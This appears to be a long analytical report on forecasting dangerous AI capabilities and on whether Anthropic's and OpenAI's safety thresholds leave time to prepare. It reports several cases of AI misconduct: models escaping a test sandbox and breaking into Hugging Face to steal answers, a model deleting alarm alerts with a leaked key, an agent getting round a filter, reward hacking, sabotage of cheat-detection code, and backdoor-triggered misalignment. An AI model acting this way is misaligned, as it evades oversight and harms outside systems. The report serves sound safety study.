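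A separate report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses past cases and expert opinion to try to estimate harm. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of operational risk also finds significant results. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar estimates, all very uncertain. Their agreement is reassuring about the reasoning, but it doesn't test the forecast against an outcome. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

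A health ministry may still be able to use such forecasts to compare its options. If the experts overestimated every risk tenfold, the risk in the influenza scenario would be 0.125 per cent without safeguards and 0.04 per cent with them, so the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of it. The comparison would be wrong if the experts had misjudged how well the safeguards work, for instance by overestimating how reliable protection against jailbreaks is. Testers can measure the safeguards' effectiveness, unlike the overall risk, without waiting for an epidemic.

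## Do dangerous capabilities come from targeted training or as side effects?

Training plans can give early warning of a dangerous ability only if developers have to train for it directly. Some dangerous abilities may be side effects of training for ordinary skills that customers pay for. The best-documented dispute over which of these happened is about how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at breaking into software. Anthropic attributes the skill to general progress, while some outsiders suspect direct training. Only Anthropic has the records that would settle the dispute, but experiments on other models give clearer evidence about how training shapes dangerous knowledge and behaviour.

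### What Mythos Preview could do

An exploit is a working way to use a software flaw, or vulnerability, for example to take control of a computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. When a user told it to, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Outsiders could check little of this at first, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret.

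Tests on known flaws allow a fairer comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Some of the results below come from newer public benchmarks, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Programs fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
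| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, and ExploitGym switched off several standard protections, so these counts overstate what the model could do to a well-protected computer. ExploitBench kept such protections on. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

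*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise, about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

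The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on the first network could be luck, but the success on the second simulation also suggests that the model had improved.

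### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one score, adapting the method behind Epoch's general index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

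Epoch is less certain that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this kind of search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

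The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. That could still matter in practice, because people have to check every report.

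### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

This is plausible because repairing a program and breaking into it involve much of the same work. Both require reading unfamiliar code, working out how the program handles unexpected input, running it, and trying again when the first idea fails. A company that trains a model to repair software for hours without help is therefore also training most of the skills an intruder needs.

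Anthropic had given a similar account in October 2025. *Building AI for cyber defenders* describes the cybersecurity skills of the company's earlier models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. But it also describes a change of approach for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a small team set out to make the model better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

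So six months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had staff who knew how to train a model for security work. If the company reused their training material, as developers often do, Mythos Preview had direct training in finding flaws but none in exploiting them. Anthropic's statement would then be accurate about exploits but less accurate about the model's security skills as a whole. The word "explicitly" in the statement is consistent with this reading.

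### Two rival explanations

Beren Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to undergo serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. He considers cyberattacks almost ideal for training with automatic checks, because there is plenty of public software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic had already built sealed-off computers for training coding agents and had tested its models' attack skills for years as a safety measure. Millidge suggests that it could easily have turned those tests into training tasks.

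He bases his argument about sudden gains in one skill here on Mythos Preview's scores, which rose hugely in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. But he was speculating without inside information, and he did not address Anthropic's denial in his post. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had explicitly stated where the skills came from.

Another outsider, a machine learning researcher who writes as uberdavid, argues in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that the skill came from the way models cheat at coding tasks during training. In one case, Mythos Preview had to make a program faster and moved the slow part outside the timed section. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting program on it. Both times, the model found an assumption the designers had made and exploited it, much as an intruder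 does. On this account, Anthropic unintentionally rewarded the habit thousands of times.

The author calls this informed speculation. The examples show that the model was good at finding weaknesses in its tests, but not that cheating caused that skill. A model that understands computer systems well would be better at both cheating and exploiting software, however it gained that understanding. Earlier models also cheated at coding tasks but remained poor at building exploits.

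### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Direct training is the simplest explanation for a large jump in one skill, but a side effect could also produce one. Exploits usually need many correct steps in a row, so, as with long answers that count only when perfect, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate. If an exploit takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 82 per cent of the time succeeds in about 2 per cent of attempts, and a model that gets each step right 92 per cent of the time succeeds in about 19 per cent. The success rate on ExploitGym rose by a similar amount, from 1.7 to 17 per cent. The number of steps is invented and real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows that a tenfold jump does not require targeted training.

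A test on AISI's simulated network shows the same effect. The average number of completed steps rose only from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers went from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview was also unusually strong in general. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead. Epoch estimated its lead in cybersecurity at seven months, but the interval around that estimate is wide, so the two leads could be the same size. That weakens Millidge's argument from the pattern of scores, though the two indexes use different tests and trend lines.

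OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the company's first trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. It scored 78 per cent on cybersecurity exercises, up from 67 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 65 per cent on operating a computer, up from 38 per cent. Because the gain in operating a computer was larger, outsiders who tried to guess the training from the scores would probably have picked the wrong skill. An earlier model already had some ability to find vulnerabilities. In December 2025, according to OpenAI, three new flaws in React, a popular tool for building websites, came to light after a security engineer used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a different flaw.

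The side-effect explanation fits Claude Opus 5 less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that it had no specific training for cyber tasks. It still did better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the skill coming from general progress. But it was substantially worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, even though it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests. If general ability alone explained the skill, the two models should have been closer at exploiting vulnerabilities.

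Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 lacked, or it may be a larger model with abilities that the general tests miss. Anthropic may also have kept some material out of Opus 5's training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic's "avoiding relevant training". Anthropic had already tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7 in April, experimenting during training with ways to reduce that model's cyber skills in particular while making it notably better at advanced software engineering. If such methods work well, the ability to exploit software is at least partly separable from the ability to write it.

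If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview both date from after pretraining, much of the improvement in exploits came from later training, so a larger pretraining run can't be the full explanation. That later training could have consisted of ordinary coding tasks or attacks.

Anthropic's statement is the only first-hand evidence about how it trained Mythos Preview, and nothing in the test results contradicts it. It deserves more weight than outsiders' guesses, even though the company has an interest in how people see the model. The model's dangerous capabilities most likely came mainly from general training in coding, perhaps with help from training in finding and repairing flaws, though Opus 5's results are a good reason not to be too sure of this.

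### What would settle it

Anthropic could say what share of the training tasks involved security, and whether any rewarded a working exploit. An outside reviewer could confirm the answer without publishing the tasks. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, so this kind of access is possible. Test scores from checkpoints throughout training would also help. If exploit scores rose along with general coding scores before training included any security tasks, the side-effect explanation would be much stronger.

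An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could give two copies of a pretrained model the same amount of further training, but leave all the security tasks out of one copy's training. Suppose the copy trained with security tasks exploited 157 of the flaws in ExploitGym. If the other copy exploited 150, the skill would be almost entirely a side effect. If it exploited 30, the security tasks would account for most of the skill. The developer would first have to decide what counts as a security task, which is difficult because many ordinary software faults are also vulnerabilities.

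Millidge expects existing open models to reach similar attack skills within a year if somebody trains them this way. If they do, that would show that targeted training is enough to produce the skill, but not that Anthropic used the same method.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment of this kind for biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models were alike except that some were trained without text the researchers had identified as relevant to biological threats.

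To find that text, the researchers first searched every document for terms from a list. Harmless documents, such as one about vaccine policy, can contain several of these terms, so in one version of the filter a small language model then classified the documents the search had picked out. The search took little computation and cleared most of the collection, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

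The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering also made the models hard to tamper with. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, and safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models still substantially resisted tampering after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is only about 0.05 per cent of the amount of text used in the original training, so a determined attacker could train on more.

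The unfiltered models acquired the dangerous knowledge as a side effect of ordinary pretraining, but the developer could have prevented this by choosing different data. A capability can therefore be unplanned but still under the developer's control, as long as the developer thinks of it before training begins.

The method has important limits. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with a web search tool could regain much of what the filter had removed. The tests mostly measured knowledge, which is only part of what a person needs in a laboratory. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

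Filtering training data would probably work less well for cyberattacks. Hacking depends less on rare facts than on reading and reasoning about code, and a developer can't remove code from the training data of a model it wants to sell to programmers. It could remove guides to exploitation, but if Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview is right, a strong enough model would still learn to exploit software without much of that material.

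### Narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a side effect that was much harder to foresee. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

The model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave users harmful advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this sense, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect was weaker in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

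To find out what caused the change, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned, so learning to write flawed code could not explain the effect on its own. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. In a further test, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

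Other researchers soon reproduced the effect without training on code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. The effect is therefore not limited to GPT-4o or to training on insecure code.

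OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the network they associated with a "toxic persona". Narrow training on bad advice strengthened this pattern. Artificially strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. A model learns to imitate many kinds of writer in pretraining, and on this explanation, the easiest way for it to fit the bad advice is to become more like an unpleasant one. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

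Those experiments used deliberately bad training data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments where they knew such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Much of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which again suggests that the apparent meaning of an act matters as well as the act itself.

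This result supports part of uberdavid's argument, since cheating at coding tasks changed the model's behaviour far beyond those tasks. But the experiment did not show that the model had gained any new skill, and neither did the other experiments on emergent misalignment. A model can become more inclined to cause harm without becoming more capable of it. These experiments are good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects on behaviour, but weak evidence about where Mythos Preview's skills came from.

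### Unplanned but foreseeable

Anthropic wanted Mythos Preview to read large programs, reason about them and work for hours without help. Building exploits requires these skills, so even if Anthropic never trained the model for that task, someone who knew those goals could have predicted that it would get better at attacking software. A skill that a developer did not specifically plan can still be foreseeable from the skills it did plan.

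People foresaw the general direction. In October 2025, Anthropic said AI in cybersecurity had reached an inflection point and warned that progress could become quite fast. Models throughout 2025 had sophisticated cyber skills, and Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The timing was much harder to predict. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and the model had almost never developed an exploit on its own in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following month.

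A developer could look for such skills methodically by listing the abilities a harmful task requires and testing the model for each one. For cyberattacks in early 2026, these tests would have shown strong coding, strong flaw-finding and very weak exploitation. Exploitation was the obvious ability to watch, and a test with partial credit might have shown it improving. ExploitBench, which appeared after Mythos Preview, gives partial credit by dividing the work into 16 capabilities.

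Emergent misalignment was an unexpected side effect of training. Before publishing their findings, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. Developers who had read all 6,000 training examples would have expected the model to write insecure code and do little else unusual. Once the effect was known, others could guess that training on bad medical advice might have a similar effect, and it did. The first case of a side effect may come without warning, but it makes later cases of the same kind foreseeable.

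Lists of component skills also produce false alarms, because almost every harmful task shares some skills with a useful one. Models with expert-level scores in virology, for instance, did not measurably help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

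## Have safety thresholds left enough time to prepare?

AI companies have based much of their preparation for catastrophic risk on capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability in advance and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, or the company can no longer rule that out, the company adds safeguards or stops. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frontier AI safety policies companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

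So far, companies have named the main dangers about two years before they had to act on them, but specific warnings came at most about three months ahead. That was usually enough time to protect a product before its release, which a company can postpone, but it was not enough to prevent harm during testing.

### From test scores to a decision

A threshold policy works only if someone has identified the right danger, the tests can detect it, and the safeguards can be ready in time. A promise to stop makes the last condition easier to meet because the company holds the model back until the safeguards exist. It doesn't help against a danger that nobody tests for, or one that does harm during the test.

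OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

The tests seldom give a clear answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the severely harmful past cyberattacks the company studied had each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do a lot of damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI has one test for each skill. A model that passes all three may still be unable to carry out a serious attack, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders. But OpenAI can no longer rule out that the model could do so, and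 it adds the safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The predecessor had fallen short on consistency, but it scored 87 per cent on the test for that skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, an outside security company. Passing the tests still changed OpenAI's obligations substantially.

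A threshold's wording can be as uncertain as the scores. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the first policies from Anthropic and OpenAI and found them too vague and not cautious enough. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, which reasonable people could interpret differently. Safeguards cost money, so a company has a reason to prefer a narrower reading.

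### How much time does a trend leave?

Suppose a government decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete cyberattack tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the best current model can manage 5 hours. If the length of task grows at a steady rate, then

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The gap from 5 hours to 40 is eightfold, so closing it takes three doublings (log₂ 8 = 3). The table uses AISI's two estimated doubling times for cyber tasks, 8 and 4.7 months, and the recent figure of about 4 months for software tasks. The last column assumes that a model arrives 7 months ahead of the trend, which was Epoch's central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills.

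| Doubling time | Time to threshold on trend | Time if a model is 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5 months |

Protection that takes 18 months to put in place will be ready in time only if the doubling time is 8 months, the slowest case, and progress stays on trend. If the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, the government's lead time shrinks from 24 months to 14, and a jump like that of Mythos Preview halves that to 7.

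The same formula also shows when preparation has to begin. If the doubling time is 8 months, a government that needs 18 months to prepare must start when the best model can do tasks of about 8 hours, a factor of 4.8 below the threshold. If the doubling time is 4 months, it must start when the best model can do tasks of less than 2 hours, a factor of 23 below the threshold. A warning level that was early enough when progress was slow can therefore be far too late when progress is fast, even if the danger threshold stays the same.

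These figures are probably optimistic. They hold only if the government knows which length of task is dangerous and can measure horizons that long, and if work starts on the day of the warning. In May 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Four thresholds in sixteen months

Anthropic and OpenAI made four notable threshold decisions between May 2025 and September 2026. The third column gives the date of the company's first threshold policy, and the fourth gives a later, more specific public warning.

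| Decision | Date | First policy | Specific warning | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2023 | February 2025 | Released with the safeguards |
| OpenAI: High in biology for ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | December 2023 | June 2025 | Released with the safeguards |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | December 2023 | November 2025 | Paying ChatGPT users first, other developers later |
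| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity for Astra | September 2026 | December 2023 | August 2026 | Parts of development and release delayed |

The policies came 19 to 32 months before the decisions, which is longer than the 18 months in the example. But nobody could have worked out from a list written in 2023 when a particular filter or security team had to be ready. The specific warnings came three and a half weeks to about three months before the decisions.

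### Biology in 2025

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold that triggers it is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below this threshold but had improved at some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model whether or not tests showed that the model required it. The company wanted the protections in place before they were needed and expected to make mistakes that it could correct with practice.

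The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who reported ways to bypass them, and it aimed to strengthen the classifiers against each new method within days or weeks.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters. If the parameters take up a terabyte and the limit is 5 megabytes a second, a thief needs more than two days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so they did not fully protect against a hostile state.

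Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching this level and that it was strengthening its safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

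Both companies had a practical reason for acting before they were sure. Anthropic found that the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish whether they have crossed it. If ability doubles every four months and the tests take three, the best models will be about 70 per cent more capable by the time the results are in.

The biology safeguards probably came early enough, at least against misuse by novices. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models from the summer of 2025 did no better than those with only the internet, although the trial could have missed a small benefit. If the models were not yet dangerous, the companies had time to improve the safeguards before they were needed. However, the safeguards also blocked some legitimate questions.

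### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI forecast fairly well when its models would reach the next safety threshold. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI judged the model to be below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that level soon. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026, less than three months later.

OpenAI says the safeguards for that model took months of intensive work. If it had started only when it published the forecast, it would have had little time to spare. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatically monitoring conversations, and issuing strikes against accounts. Users who often asked for risky but legitimate security work had to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. According to The Decoder, paying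 ChatGPT users got the model first, and access through the API, which other companies use to build products, would follow.

A dispute soon began over another safeguard in OpenAI's framework, protection against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work inside the company. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not put this protection in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety policies. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

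OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of a model's ability to work independently for long periods and relied on indirect tests. Even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, it settled what the framework required in a document published the day it released the model, so anyone who had planned around the earlier wording could not have known which safeguards to expect.

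### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave the model first to its own staff and then to a small group of outside organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic supported this effort, Project Glasswing, with free use of the model.

The project deliberately gave defenders more lead time, but how much more depends on how soon attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter most because users can train the safeguards away. If the best open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a head start that began in April would have ended between August and November 2026. Millidge guesses that open models could reach this level within a year, which would allow a somewhat longer head start.

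Finding flaws is faster than repairing them. Suppose the partners find 10,000 serious flaws at the start and software makers repair 1,000 a month. 6,000 flaws remain after four months and 3,000 after seven. Users then have to install the repairs, but a hospital may not be able to switch off an old machine to do so. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

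When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fixed almost none of the flaws it had found. The later rise in publicly recorded vulnerabilities suggests that they began fixing flaws faster, because companies often publish a vulnerability once they have a fix for it. But the rise does not show what share of Mythos Preview's findings they had fixed or how many users had installed the fixes. Judging how well defenders used the time would require both figures.

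Keeping the model away from attackers was also difficult, and weak security at one supplier can end a head start of several months in a day. Within weeks, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company was looking into a claim of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers. At that point, Anthropic had found no sign that the breach had spread beyond the supplier's systems.

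Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of harm that the model might cause on its own initiative as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these were dangerous at this model's level of ability, but it wrote that the same standard of care would not be good enough for much more capable models, and that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards.

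### Hugging Face

Threshold policies assume that testing happens before a model can do damage, but in July 2026 models did damage during a test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in a sealed-off environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*.

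OpenAI had named cyberattacks as a danger and already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it misjudged where the danger would appear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models used by its staff and on large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It left some other runs unmonitored even though the models in them could use tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Testers often remove such safeguards because refusals would hide what a model can do, so a very capable model can have very little protection around it during testing.

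GPT-5.3-Codex had shown signs of this behaviour in tests five months earlier. One simulated attack set off too many alarms, and the exercise blocked the model from finishing. The model found a key that the designers had left exposed in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success. OpenAI described the episode as realistic but unintended. In hindsight, it was also a warning that a model might attack the systems around a test instead of the target inside it.

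Anthropic found the same problem when it searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Two companies missed the same danger, which suggests that the fault lay more in how the industry thought about testing than in one badly configured computer. Anthropic's search also shows that a company may learn of a dangerous event only when it looks for one.

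### What OpenAI paused

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from working in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet more strictly and to widen its monitoring. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the work. That should bring the response time to about an hour, whereas the Hugging Face attack went on over a weekend. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

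Problems continued after the new controls were introduced. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had begun another pause after an agent in a training run got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case the tests worked as intended, because they found the fault before the public could use the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within weeks, by November.

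### Critical in cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Some critics thought the July models had already crossed this line. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but he pointed out that the exploits in the attack might not have covered every level of severity. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.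 OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold but promised a technical report.

The company made its first Critical decision about a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that after a few days of tests it could no longer rule out Critical. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had done something similar with an operating system.

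OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model broadly on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber skills limited at first to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the company's public warning. For the public, the lead time was positive, because the safeguards came before the product. Inside OpenAI, it was roughly zero, because the model already had the ability when the company recognised it. That is a serious weakness at the Critical level, where safeguards are supposed to protect development as well.

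OpenAI could move so quickly partly because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to start rebuilding its security in July. Without the attack, it would have had to begin much of that work in August. Some of its preparation for Astra therefore came from an accident, which a policy can't rely on.

Whether 27 days was enough also depends on how good the safeguards are. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, such as classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower. The company judged for itself that all the layers together were sufficient.

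Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also wrongly stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones that have nothing to do with security. With more time, OpenAI could probably have made the safeguards more precise.

### Promises to stop, and duties to forecast

The promise to stop depends less on forecasting than any other part of a threshold policy. If a company really will wait for its safeguards, a late warning delays its work and loses it money but does not leave people unprotected. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

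Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published risk reports, such as the one for Mythos Preview, and on plans for future safety work. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that if other companies are close behind, one company's pause delays the danger only briefly, and the companies that carry on may be less careful. But the condition removes the pause when time is shortest, when several companies are about to reach the same ability. Anthropic then has to have its safeguards ready on time, so its forecasts matter more than they did under the old policy.

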